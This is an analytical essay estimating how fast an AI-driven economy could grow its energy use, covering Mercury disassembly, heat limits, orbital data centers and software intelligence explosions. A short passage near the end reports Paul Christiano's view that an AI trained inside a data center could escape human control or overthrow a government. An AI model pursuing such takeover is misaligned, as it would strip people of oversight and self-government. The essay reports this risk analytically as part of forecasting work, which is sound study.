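Sunlight at Mercury's average distance delivers about 9,000 watts per square meter, so a square meter of collector supplies 3,000 watts. It weighs 3.92 kilograms, but because half of the material is unsuitable, the machines have to lift 7.84 kilograms to make it. The energy payback time follows:

energy for lifting = 7.84 kg × 9 MJ/kg = 71 MJ

total energy, if lifting gets a tenth = 710 MJ

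payback time = 710 MJ / 3,000 W = 235,000 seconds, or 2.7 days

If collectors started work at once, the swarm could double every two days. With the five-year delay, the lag formula for energy systems gives a growth rate of 0.98 per year, or a doubling every eight and a half months. The doubling time is shorter than the delay because, while one batch of collectors is on its way, each collector already in place supplies the energy for more than 600 others.

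Growing from one square kilometer to the full swarm takes about 55 doublings. At this payback time, the launches would end after about 36 years. The published figure is 31 years, apparently because it leaves out the energy for lifting the unsuitable half of the material. Counting only the 3.92 kilograms in each finished square meter gives 31.5 years.

The table keeps the payback time at 2.7 days and varies the delay. It does not account for heat. The last collectors would start operating one delay after the final launch.

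| Delay | Doubling time | Time until the last launch |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 15 months | 63 years |
| 5 years | 8.5 months | 36 years |
| 1 year | 10 weeks | 10 years |
| 6 months | 6 weeks | 6 years |
| 1 month | 12 days | 21 months |
| None | 2 days | 3.4 months |

Cutting the delay from five years to six months makes the project six times as fast. Other changes matter much less. If each collector took ten times as much energy, the project would last 59 years instead of 36, and starting with 1,000 square kilometers of panels instead of one would save only seven years.

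Armstrong and Sandberg chose five years as a cautious figure, and noted that it is far longer than the 88 days Mercury takes to orbit the Sun. An upper bound on growth should instead use the shortest delay that physics allows, which might be a few months or less.

### Heat on Mercury

The plan sends an enormous amount of power to a small planet. thequantummilkman, in *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*, asks how hot the surface would get if all the Sun's output turned to heat there. Mercury has a surface area A of 7.4 × 10¹³ square meters. It would warm up until it radiated heat as fast as it received it:

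T = (3.8 × 10²⁶ / (σA))^(1/4) ≈ 97,000 kelvin

where σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant. No solid survives anything close to this. Rock and iron melt at about 2,000 kelvin and boil at about 3,000, and even tantalum hafnium carbide, which has one of the highest known melting points, melts at about 4,000.

Mercury's surface would be cooler than that, because most of the collectors would still be on their way when the last material left the planet. The swarm grows about 137-fold in five years, so less than 1% of it would be working by then. That fraction would supply roughly 9 × 10²³ watts. If nine-tenths of that became heat on the planet, the surface would reach about 21,000 kelvin, which is still hot enough to vaporize the machinery.

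To keep the machinery solid, the project would have to stop increasing its power once the surface reached some maximum temperature. thequantummilkman estimates that this would happen around two decades into the plan. The table gives the time needed to supply Mercury's full 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules at several temperatures. The first estimate assumes, as thequantummilkman does, that half of the energy lifts material and half becomes heat. The last column uses Armstrong and Sandberg's figure of a tenth for lifting and treats the rest as heat.

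| Surface temperature | Heat radiated | Time if half the energy lifts material | Time if a tenth does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 K | 4 × 10¹⁸ W | 14,000 years | 120,000 years |
| 2,000 K | 7 × 10¹⁹ W | 850 years | 7,600 years |
| 3,000 K | 3 × 10²⁰ W | 170 years | 1,500 years |
| 4,000 K | 10²¹ W | 53 years | 480 years |

These times are somewhat too short because they treat Mercury's surface area as constant. As the planet shrinks, its surface area and the energy needed to lift each kilogram both fall with the square of its radius. The two effects cancel, so the machines can remove mass at a constant rate. Every kilogram therefore takes as long to remove as the first, which needs the full 9 megajoules. This makes the whole job two-thirds longer, or about 88 years in the best case in the table.

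The objection rules out the 31-year schedule as written, but does not set a physical limit. Armstrong and Sandberg point out that electromagnetic launchers with superconducting coils could in theory be almost perfectly efficient. If 99% of the energy went into lifting, the 850 years at 2,000 kelvin would fall to under nine years. But known superconductors work only at very low temperatures, and nobody has a design for receiving so much power on a glowing planet with so little loss.

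### The limit on focused sunlight

In an online discussion of the plan, a critic raised a different objection, that concentrating so much of the Sun's power on Mercury would break the second law of thermodynamics. The objection holds for mirrors and lenses, which can make the Sun fill more of the target's sky but can't make any part of the Sun's surface look brighter. At most, the Sun's surface fills the whole sky, and the target settles at that surface's temperature, about 5,800 kelvin. If mirrors could make the target hotter than the Sun's surface, an engine could produce work from the temperature difference while the mirrors kept returning heat to the target, which would be a perpetual motion machine.

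The most power that mirrors could deliver to Mercury is therefore the Sun's output multiplied by the ratio of the two surface areas. The critic took the Sun's radius to be half a million times Mercury's, and got about 10¹⁵ watts. In fact the Sun's radius is 696,000 kilometers and Mercury's is 2,440, a ratio of about 285. The correct limit is

3.85 × 10²⁶ W / 285² ≈ 5 × 10²¹ W

or about 5 million times the critic's figure. The plan's peak of 9 × 10²³ watts exceeds this limit by a factor of about 200, whereas the critic thought the factor was a billion. Focused sunlight at the limit would also be more than solid machinery could stand, since a surface at 4,000 kelvin radiates only about a quarter as much.

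Sandberg replied that the collectors would convert sunlight into electricity and beam the power to receivers on Mercury, for instance as microwaves, rather than shine sunlight on the planet. The focusing limit does not apply to power sent this way. The critic answered that any method of concentrating the energy would break the second law, but did not account for the heat the collectors give off. A joule of sunlight carries about 0.0002 joules per kelvin of entropy. If a collector turns a third of it into electricity and radiates the rest at 400 kelvin, the waste heat carries away about 0.0017 joules per kelvin, so total entropy rises, as the second law requires. On a much smaller scale, a solar-powered laboratory could already heat a plasma far above the temperature of the Sun's surface.

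Sandberg is right about the second law, but his reply does not solve the problem of melting machinery. He acknowledged that waste heat was "by no means trivial" and could slow mining that was too concentrated in one place.

### Ways around the heat

Making the collectors lighter looks like the best solution. Armstrong and Sandberg suggest a film about a thousandth of a millimeter thick on a network of struts, which could weigh far less than 3.92 kilograms per square meter. If the collectors weighed 100 grams per square meter, as much as the plastic solar film Binder designed for use on Earth, the swarm would need only about 2.5% of Mercury. thequantummilkman shows that removing a small fraction of a planet takes about five-thirds of that fraction of the energy needed to take the whole planet apart. If half of the energy went into lifting, the job would take about 36 years at 2,000 kelvin,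 or about two at 4,000.

Lighter collectors would also take less than two hours to produce as much energy as they required. But with a five-year delay, the doubling time would fall only from eight and a half months to five months, so a fast project would still need a shorter delay.

Sandberg now favors still lighter foils called statites, which hover because the pressure of sunlight balances the Sun's gravity. A perfectly reflecting foil can do this if it weighs no more than about 1.5 grams per square meter. At that weight, a complete swarm at Mercury's distance would have a mass of about 6 × 10¹⁹ kilograms, less than a tenth that of the largest asteroid, Ceres. This figure is a minimum, because real collectors also need equipment to convert and transmit power. It still supports Sandberg's remark that he no longer needs Mercury, only the biggest asteroids.

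Asteroids also make it easier to get rid of heat. Lifting a kilogram off Ceres takes about 0.13 megajoules, roughly 70 times less than on Mercury, while sunlight at Ceres is only about 50 times weaker. If half the energy went into lifting and the surface stayed at 1,000 kelvin, machines could take Ceres apart in about 15 years, compared with 14,000 for Mercury. They could also work on thousands of smaller asteroids at once.

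Material from the asteroid belt would need about a year to reach Mercury's orbit on the path that takes the least energy, which would add to the delay. The whole belt also contains less than 1% of Mercury's mass, so it could supply a swarm of thin foils but not the half-millimeter sheets in the original plan. Sandberg thinks the harder problem is planning, because someone has to decide how many machines of each kind to build at each stage.

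thequantummilkman also suggests catching material in orbit. Machines on Mercury would toss rock a few hundred meters up, and a heavy metal satellite skimming past would scoop it up and carry it away. The collision would release about 9 megajoules for each kilogram of rock, enough to vaporize much of it. But a scoop 100 times as heavy as its load would warm by only about 200 °C, and it could radiate that heat far from the planet. Each catch would slow the scoop by about 1%, so it would need an engine or some other push to regain speed. The idea moves the heat to a place with more room for radiators, but nobody has worked out whether the scoops would survive repeated impacts or how soon they could return.

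Storing the heat inside Mercury would not help for long. Even if the heat could spread evenly through the planet, the swarm's peak power during the launches would melt the whole planet within days. But heat travels only about 25 meters through rock in a decade. A more drastic option is to let the planet boil. At 97,000 kelvin, an average iron atom would move faster than Mercury's escape velocity, so the planet would evaporate without any launchers. However, this would require a swarm that is already nearly complete and a way to collect the vapor.

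### Keeping the collectors from colliding

To catch sunlight going in every direction, the collectors need orbits tilted at many different angles, and such orbits can cross. *Ground to Dust* (2025) calculates that if the orbits became random, a collector would typically be hit within about one orbital period divided by the fraction of the Sun's light that the swarm catches. At Mercury's distance, that is 88 days for a complete swarm and about 24 years for one that catches 1%.

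Collectors could hit each other at about 48 kilometers per second, their orbital speed. A kilogram moving that fast has more than 250 times the energy released by a kilogram of TNT. The fragments would hit other collectors, so the swarm could break down into dust much faster than the initial collision rate suggests. *Dust to Dust* (2026) concludes that a complete swarm with random orbits would destroy itself immediately if left alone.

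Both papers study swarms as possible relics of extinct civilizations, with nobody left to steer them. Armstrong and Sandberg expect working collectors to have plenty of energy for small corrections, and they cite published designs for suitable orbits. Arranging the collectors in orderly belts also helps, because neighbors then move at similar speeds. In the *Ground to Dust* simulations, halving the relative speed makes the destruction take about six times as long.

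Collisions therefore limit how long an untended swarm would last more than how fast it could be built. A swarm would still need a reliable control system, and faster growth would leave operators less time to find faults in the first collectors before building millions more.

### Orbital data centers in 2026

The first large solar-powered industry in space may be computing. In November 2026 the US Federal Communications Commission authorized SpaceX to launch up to one million data-center satellites (Newsweek, *FCC Approves 1 Million SpaceX Satellites as China AI Race Heats Up*, 2026). The satellites would be 70 to 75 meters in size and would orbit at altitudes of 500 to 1,002 kilometers (Szondy, *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*, 2026). On 1 December the chipmaker Nvidia presented a version of its Vera Rubin computing platform that it had redesigned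 with SpaceX for use in space (Jewett, *Nvidia Debuts Computing Platform for Space, Working With SpaceX*, 2026).

The permit's deadlines are distant by the standards of an AI takeoff. *FCC Approves SpaceX to Launch 1 Million Orbital Data Centers* (Neenan, 2026) reports that SpaceX has until November 2033 to launch the first satellite and until November 2040 to complete the constellation. SpaceX could move faster, but Newsweek notes that the permit does not specify whether the company has to launch all one million satellites.

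The cost depends mostly on launch prices. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026) puts the early 2026 price at about $1,500 per kilogram. A panel in a suitable orbit is in sunlight almost all the time and produces three to five times as much energy as it would at a good site on the ground. Forethought estimates that solar power in orbit would cost the same as off-grid solar power on Earth if launch prices fell to about $250 per kilogram, and less than power from any present source on Earth if they fell to about $50. The table gives its cost estimates for a whole one-gigawatt data center, each including $25.6 billion for computing equipment.

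| Data center | Cost over five years |
|---|---|
| On Earth, connected to the grid | $37.6 billion |
| On Earth, solar with gas backup | $36.8 billion |
| In orbit, launch at $250 per kg | $48.2 billion |
| In orbit, launch at $100 per kg | $35.0 billion |
| In orbit, launch at $50 per kg | $30.3 billion |

The two cheaper orbital estimates also assume lighter servers. To launch payloads for $100 per kilogram, SpaceX would have to fly each stage of its Starship rocket about ten times. When Forethought published its report in May, SpaceX had reused a booster but never an upper stage.

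Others are less optimistic. The consultancy BCG, in *Space based data centers cost outlook*, estimates that orbital data centers would cost 2.5 to 3 times as much as those on the ground today. It thinks they could be technically feasible at scale in five to ten years but doubts they will compete on cost. A commenter on *Will we really put data centers in space* objected that Forethought assumes computers have the same useful life in orbit as on Earth. If the chips were still worth running after five years, a data center on the ground could keep using them, but the satellite would have reached the end of its life.

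Another disadvantage is that nobody could replace failed chips in orbit. Forethought assumes that about 9% of the chips fail each year, as in one large cluster on Earth, so a satellite would lose about 38% of its computing power in five years. Failure rates in space could be higher.

Cooling is hard in space because there is no air to carry heat away, so a data center must radiate it. Forethought calculates that a panel at 20 °C, radiating from both sides, could shed about 630 watts per square meter after allowing for the sunlight it absorbs. A one-gigawatt data center would need about 1.6 square kilometers of these panels. They would weigh about 5,700 tonnes with the light carbon-fiber design that Forethought proposes, or 77,000 tonnes if built like the radiators on the International Space Station. Nobody has flown the lighter design on this scale, but cooling looks like a matter of cost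 and weight rather than a physical barrier.

Forethought does not expect orbital data centers to provide a meaningful share of computing before 2030. In its slow scenario, about 1,100 launches carry 4 gigawatts of data centers into orbit during 2031. In its fast scenario, as much as 100 gigawatts is operating in orbit by the end of 2030. US regulators had approved launch sites for only 145 Starship launches a year, enough for about half a gigawatt. Even 100 gigawatts would be about 50 doublings short of the Mercury swarm.

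Launching everything from Earth would also slow those doublings. By Forethought's figures, a Starship burns about 4,500 tonnes of methane and oxygen to put 150 tonnes into orbit. A little over a fifth of the propellant is methane, so each kilogram of cargo takes roughly 330 megajoules of fuel. Solar panels like those on SpaceX's Starlink satellites weigh about 18 kilograms per kilowatt of steady power, so they would take about 66 days to generate as much energy as their launch fuel contained. For a complete data center, which needs about 270 launches per gigawatt, this would take five months.

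If orbital industry had to supply the energy for its own launches, its panels could therefore double no faster than about every six and a half weeks, even if making them took no energy. Power stations on the ground could supply the energy for the fuel at first, and a better launcher could use far less energy, since a kilogram gains only about 33 megajoules on its way to low orbit.

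## Turning energy bounds into a takeoff time

The time that power takes to grow from P₁ to P₂ is the doubling time D multiplied by the number of doublings between them:

time = D × log₂(P₂/P₁)

The world now uses about 18 terawatts (TW). Solar panels on all the planet's land could deliver about 6 petawatts (PW), which is 333 times as much. To reach that level, power use would have to double log₂(333) ≈ 8.4 times. The table multiplies 8.4 by the doubling times that Binder calculated for several kinds of economy.

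| Economy | Doubling time | Time from 18 TW to 6 PW |
|---|---|---|
| Thin solar film beside the factories, used only by day | 9.2 days | 2.5 months |
| Thin solar film with batteries and 1,000 km power lines | 16 days | 4.4 months |
| Present methods, running nonstop | 9 months | 6 years |
| Present methods at emergency hours | 1.2 years | 10 years |
| The same, with consumption | 2.2 years | 18 years |

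The doubling time accounts for all of this variation. Raising the ceiling to 12 PW would add one doubling to each row, which is 16 days in the second row and 1.2 years in the fourth.

The 18 TW is mostly heat, but the 6 PW is electricity. The world generates 3.6 TW of electricity today, which is 10.7 doublings below the 6 PW ceiling. Starting from 3.6 TW instead of 18 TW adds five weeks at 16 days per doubling, or 2.8 years at 1.2 years per doubling. A lower bound on the time should still start from 18 TW, because a growing economy could burn fuel to build panels, and a higher starting power gives a shorter time.

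### A slow first doubling

These times leave out the slow start that Binder describes in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, where energy output takes about four years to double after full automation and about two years to double again. If only the first doubling is slow, the fourth row of the table becomes

4 + 7.4 × 1.2 = 12.9 years

and a two-year second doubling raises this to 13.7. Lower investment would make the start slower still. With 30% of output reinvested and a one-year construction delay, the first doubling alone would take 6.7 years.

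The four years are the time needed to double the whole present energy supply with present equipment. Adding them before the 16-day doublings would turn four and a half months into 4.3 years, but anyone who had factories for solar film could leave the old power stations alone and start small with the new system. One gigawatt would take roughly 34 square kilometers of film. Growing from there to 6 PW takes 22.5 doublings, or about a year, and the new system would overtake the old one after about seven and a half months. Developing the film and building the first factories would be the slow part, and how long that would take can't be worked out from the energy calculation.

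The starting power matters more when growth is slow. Each tenfold reduction in starting power adds 3.3 doublings, which take 53 days with the film but four years with present methods.

### Continuing to the Sun's whole output

The Sun's output is about 44 doublings above present energy use. The 16-day doubling time applies only to solar film on the Earth's surface, and the film would cover all the land after 8.4 doublings. It is therefore wrong to multiply 44 by 16 days, which gives just under two years.

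Other energy sources on Earth would soon reach the heat limit. In about seven months, growth at 16 days per doubling would heat the planet's surface to the boiling point of water, the "Kelvin Limit" that DSHR's Blog (2026) describes. If people used the Sun's whole output on Earth, the surface would have to reach about 60,000 kelvin to radiate the heat away.

The calculation therefore has to treat the two stretches separately:

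time = (doublings on Earth × doubling time on Earth) + (doublings in space × doubling time in space)

There are about 36 doublings between 6 PW and the Sun's output. With the five-year delay in the plan to dismantle Mercury, each doubling takes eight and a half months, and all 36 take about 25 years. With a one-month delay, each doubling takes 12 days, and all 36 take 14 months. Both totals assume that the space industry starts with 6 PW of its own, and both ignore heat at the mines.

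A one-month delay would be hard to achieve for material from Earth, which needs about three and a half months to reach Mercury's orbit on the lowest-energy path. Faster paths exist, and material from Mercury itself has a shorter distance to travel. Until someone works out the shortest possible delay, the space stretch has no firm lower bound comparable to the one on Earth.

### Which results are lower bounds

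An economy that depends on the film with batteries and long power lines would need at least four and a half months to complete the 8.4 doublings, however well it ran its other industries. For film without batteries or long lines, the lower bound is two and a half months. Neither bound applies to nanotechnology. If machines built atom by atom could double every three days, 8.4 doublings would take 25 days.

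Ten years is an estimate of what is feasible for an automated economy that uses existing factory methods and reinvests everything. Better methods could shorten the time, while consumption, regulation or a slow start could lengthen it. The estimate also assumes that present methods can expand further than their fuel supply would allow. *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives a growth rate of 0.45 per year for an economy running on solar panels with batteries. At that rate, the same rise would take 13 years, not counting construction delays.

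The 25-year figure for the space stretch is an incomplete feasibility estimate, because nobody has designed machinery that could work at that pace without melting. The two-year figure, which assumes one rate all the way to the Sun, is neither a bound nor a feasibility estimate.

### Software that improves on a fixed power supply

These times all apply to industrial takeoff. Capability takeoff could begin earlier and move faster. According to *The Industrial Explosion*, the computing power a dollar of AI chips buys doubles about every two years and the efficiency of AI algorithms doubles in a year or less, while robot technology may take one to four years to double.

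The argument that AI ability could rise without new energy depends on a feedback loop. AI systems improve the software used to train and run AI, which lets the same chips run more or better AI researchers, and those researchers improve the software again. If progress speeds up as the loop continues, Forethought calls this a software intelligence explosion.

Whether it speeds up depends on how quickly good ideas become harder to find. Let r be the number of times that software efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. But the same chips can now run twice as many AI researchers, so

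time for the next doubling = time for the last one × 2^(1/r) / 2

Progress speeds up if r is greater than 1 and slows down if it is less. Forethought cites an estimate of 1.2 for r, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. The table shows what these values imply if the first doubling takes three months.

| r | Each doubling takes, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.8 times as long | About 4,500 years |
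| 1 | The same time | 2.5 years |
| 1.2 | 11% less time | 19 months |
| 3.6 | 39% less time | 8 months |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient. The range in r covers outcomes from an explosion within a year to progress that practically stops. Forethought estimates about a 50% chance that the software loop alone would speed up, which seems fair given how uncertain the evidence is.

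Training also slows the loop, since a leading model takes about three months to train, though adjusting an existing one takes much less time. Forethought estimates that progress could in theory reach at most about 100 times its recent pace, with effective compute doubling roughly every day. Building chip factories takes years, so an explosion that needed more chips would start much more gradually.

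Software is already improving faster than an automated economy could grow with present methods. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year, doubling about every four and a half months. At that pace, software gains would equal a 333-fold rise in power in a little over three years. That is well within Forethought's estimate of how much software can still improve, even after lowering the estimate to account for recent training runs.

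### The compute objection

Critics of the software argument reply that AI research needs experiments as well as ideas, and that experiments need chips and power. Suppose a project spends half its time on thinking and programming and the other half on experiments. If AI systems make the thinking and programming 100 times as fast, but the project has no extra chips for experiments, the whole project goes only about twice as fast. Jones and Tonetti (2026) make a similar point about production in general in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, arguing that weak links, the tasks that improve most slowly, would restrain a growth explosion.

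Supporters answer that better AI researchers could also get more out of each experiment by choosing tests more carefully, stopping failures sooner and learning more from small models. An efficient training method also reduces the compute needed for the next experiment. The objection is strongest for improvements that work only at large scale, since a lab can't observe a large training run without doing one, however good its researchers are.

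The sixfold annual gain doesn't settle the dispute, because AI companies achieved it while rapidly adding chips. Nobody has measured how fast algorithms would improve with a fixed supply of computing power, which automated researchers would have to share with their own experiments.

AI companies' use of computing power suggests that they consider it valuable for research. 许, in *SemiAnalysis创始人：到2028年，全球大部分AI算力只属于两家公司*, reports estimates by Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis. Patel expects AI companies to use most of their new computing capacity to develop their next models, because they see a higher return there than in selling access to current ones. OpenAI and Anthropic pay $25 million to $50 million per megawatt for capacity that normally costs $10 million to $15 million. They would have less reason to pay so much if they could make the same progress on a fixed supply,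 though they also want capacity for customers.

*The Industrial Explosion* points out that certain technologies might not advance faster until after an industrial explosion has begun, because researchers would first need physical equipment for their experiments. For example, new drug and battery designs have to be tested physically as well as in simulation.

But AI systems might become dangerous before they reach any of these limits. In *Paul Christiano*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) reports Christiano's view that a system trained entirely inside a data center could have abilities that left people little chance of competing with it or controlling it. Christiano puts the chance of a superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year at one in three, if nobody slows development. Christiano also proposed measuring takeoff by the growth of world output, but in this scenario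 the decisive change could come before output had grown much.

### How fast AI's power supply is growing

Horton (2026), in *AI is going to run out of power*, cites a projection that AI data centers in the United States will grow from 5 gigawatts in 2025 to 50 by 2030, doubling every 18 months. Another five years at that pace would bring them to 500 gigawatts, more electricity than all American users buy today.

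Dylan Patel's estimates are much higher. 许 reports that OpenAI and Anthropic will each pass 5 gigawatts by the end of 2026, and that together they will have more than 100 by 2028. To go from about 10 to 100 gigawatts in two years, their power would have to double every seven months. The two companies alone would have twice as much power in 2028 as all American AI data centers would have in 2030 under the other projection. Some of their capacity may be abroad, but this can't explain the whole gap.

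Current delays make the higher figure look hard to reach. *Booming AI Demand Collides With the Grid* puts the time to design and build a large data center at 18 to 24 months, while new power stations typically take several years. AI companies have responded by building their own generators instead of waiting for the grid. In October 2025, OpenAI and Oracle ordered a 2.3-gigawatt gas plant in Texas, which SemiAnalysis describes as the largest order ever for on-site gas generation.

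None of these rates measures how fast world energy supply could double, because AI's power use can also grow by taking a larger share of existing electricity.

### The dispute over a thousandfold rise

In an online debate about how fast AI could transform industry, one participant gave less than a 0.1% chance that energy use would rise a thousandfold within 10 to 20 years. Others considered it quite possible. A thousandfold rise takes ten doublings, so they disagreed about whether energy use could double every one to two years.

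The skeptic's first reason was that the last tenfold rise in energy use took about a century, and the fastest doubling, from 1960 to 1978, took 18 years. Power stations take five to ten years to build. The skeptic argued that an AI system might build more of them at once but could hardly build each one much faster. At 1,000 times present use, known fossil fuel reserves would run out within three months. Supplying that much power from space would take about 20 million square kilometers of solar panels.

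Another participant stressed that AI systems have no hands. They could design a revolutionary power station, but people would first have to build the factories to make the tools needed to build it. This participant thought the Manhattan Project would probably have taken four years even with complete plans for the atomic bomb.

The other side replied that past growth depended on human workers and ideas, whereas a million superintelligent systems directing a cooperative country could design an economy that expanded much faster. They thought large-scale fusion or even a Dyson swarm was plausible within five years of human-level AI, if governments did not restrict growth. One of them cited fruit flies, whose total mass can double in two days, as evidence that matter can organize itself quickly.

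The historical argument is weak once robots can build robots, because the shortage of workers that held back past growth would be gone. At 1.2 years per doubling, a thousandfold rise would take 12 years with present methods. If the first two doublings were slow, it would take about 15.5 years.

Long construction times don't exclude such a rise either. Suppose that an automated economy could grow at 1.15 per year without delays, as *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates for present technology, but had to wait an average of two and a half years for its equipment. The lag formula gives

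λ × 0.87 × e^(2.5λ) = 1

λ = 0.41 per year

and ten doublings would take about 17 years. This assumes full reinvestment and an economy that already makes the right mix of goods.

The argument about fuel applies only to an economy that keeps burning it. The skeptic also overestimated reserves at 250 years of present use, probably by adding up how long coal, oil and gas would each last at their own rates of use. Together, they would meet present demand for only about 70 years.

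The skeptic's argument about the ceiling on energy use is stronger. A thousandfold rise from 18 TW would take 18 PW, three times what solar panels on all the land could deliver. The estimate for panels in space was, if anything, too low, since at 50% efficiency they would cover 30 million square kilometers, about the area of Africa. Fusion could supply the power, but the heat would warm the planet by about 10 °C before feedbacks. A thousandfold rise in useful energy is easier, since 6 PW of electricity would be enough.

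The believers' reasons show that rapid growth may be possible, but not that it would happen within five years. Flies can reproduce without building reactors, but fusion stations would probably take a long time to build. Nobody in the exchange described an energy system that could multiply that quickly on Earth and then continue in space.

A probability below 0.1% is still hard to defend. A hypothetical forecaster might give a 40% chance that full automation arrives within five years, a 50% chance that governments then allow rapid growth, and a 30% chance that owners invest enough to approach the maximum rate. Multiplying these gives 6%. To get below 0.1%, all three probabilities would have to be under 10%, or one would have to be extremely low.

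Growth that economists would call explosive might still be too slow to increase energy use a thousandfold in 20 years. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) examines whether automation could make the economy grow about ten times as fast. One reason it might is that a growing AI workforce would allow output to increase faster than its inputs. If that meant growth of 30% a year and energy use grew at the same rate, a thousandfold increase would take 26 years. To reach it in 20 years, energy use would have to grow 41% a year, and to reach it in ten, energy use would have to double every year.

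### Where the debate stood in late 2026

More recent disagreements are about when AI will reach the point where takeoff starts, and whether software can then improve by itself. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Dwarkesh Patel (2026) hosted a discussion between Ege Erdil, now at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. Erdil gave a software-only explosion a 10 to 20% chance over the next three years, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Kokotajlo thought it slightly more likely than not that AI companies would fully automate their research in 2027, and expected progress to speed up greatly afterward. Erdil accepted that the feedback loop was possible but thought the evidence too weak to justify high confidence.

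Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. An earlier interview with Patel began from the claim that human-level AI was three decades away, so Erdil's expectations have apparently moved a good deal. Patel's have too. Patel argued for a year and a half that AI systems were held back by their limited ability to learn on the job, but now expects superintelligence by 2030 (Patel 2026, *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*).

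The energy calculation shows what each date for full automation would imply, but not which date is right. If full automation came in 2028, present methods with a slow start could raise energy use a thousandfold by about 2044. If it came in 2040, the same growth would take until the mid-2050s. Reaching a thousandfold increase much sooner would require both early automation and better methods, such as the solar film.

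Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed that their probabilities were not very far apart, and that even the lower one justified serious planning. This is sensible, because a 10 to 20% chance of a sudden rise in capability is a large risk for a government to ignore, even if the industrial takeoff that followed would take years.

### A checklist for takeoff estimates

1. *A bound mistaken for a forecast.* Check what share of output the owners reinvest and whether anyone has a reason to grow that fast. An automated economy that reinvested half its output would double every 20 months by Binder's estimate, so 8.4 doublings would take 14 years instead of ten.

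2. *Heat confused with electricity.* The starting power and the ceiling should use the same units. Areas can cause similar errors. A participant in the thousandfold debate cited a document that put the sunlight reaching the Earth at 44 PW, a quarter of the true figure. It had apparently multiplied 342 watts per square meter, the average over the whole sphere, by the area of the Earth's disc. That mistake removes two doublings.

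3. *Lags omitted.* The faster the growth, the more a delay matters, as *The AI Industrial Explosion* points out. Adding 30 days to every delay in the solar film system would lengthen its doubling time from 16 days to 26. The same 30 days would add only about three weeks to a doubling time of 1.2 years.

4. *One growth rate used throughout.* Ask where the economy runs out of land, fuel or ways to get rid of heat, and whether the calculation changes its rate there. Any estimate that goes from present energy use to the Sun's output at one rate has skipped this step.

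5. *Energy treated as a measure of intelligence.* If chips and software stayed the same and AI kept its present share of power, 8.4 doublings of energy would give it 333 times as much computation. Forethought counts roughly a thousandfold increase in effective compute for a jump as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. The entire rise from 18 TW to 6 PW would therefore be worth less than one such jump, while better software could provide several without a single new power station.

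6. *The list of sources assumed complete.* Thomson's estimate of the Sun's age failed because nobody knew about fusion. For a takeoff time, the most important omission would be a source that multiplies faster, even if it is no larger than the ones already listed. Repeating the calculation with half the doubling time shows how much depends on this, since every duration on Earth then falls by half.
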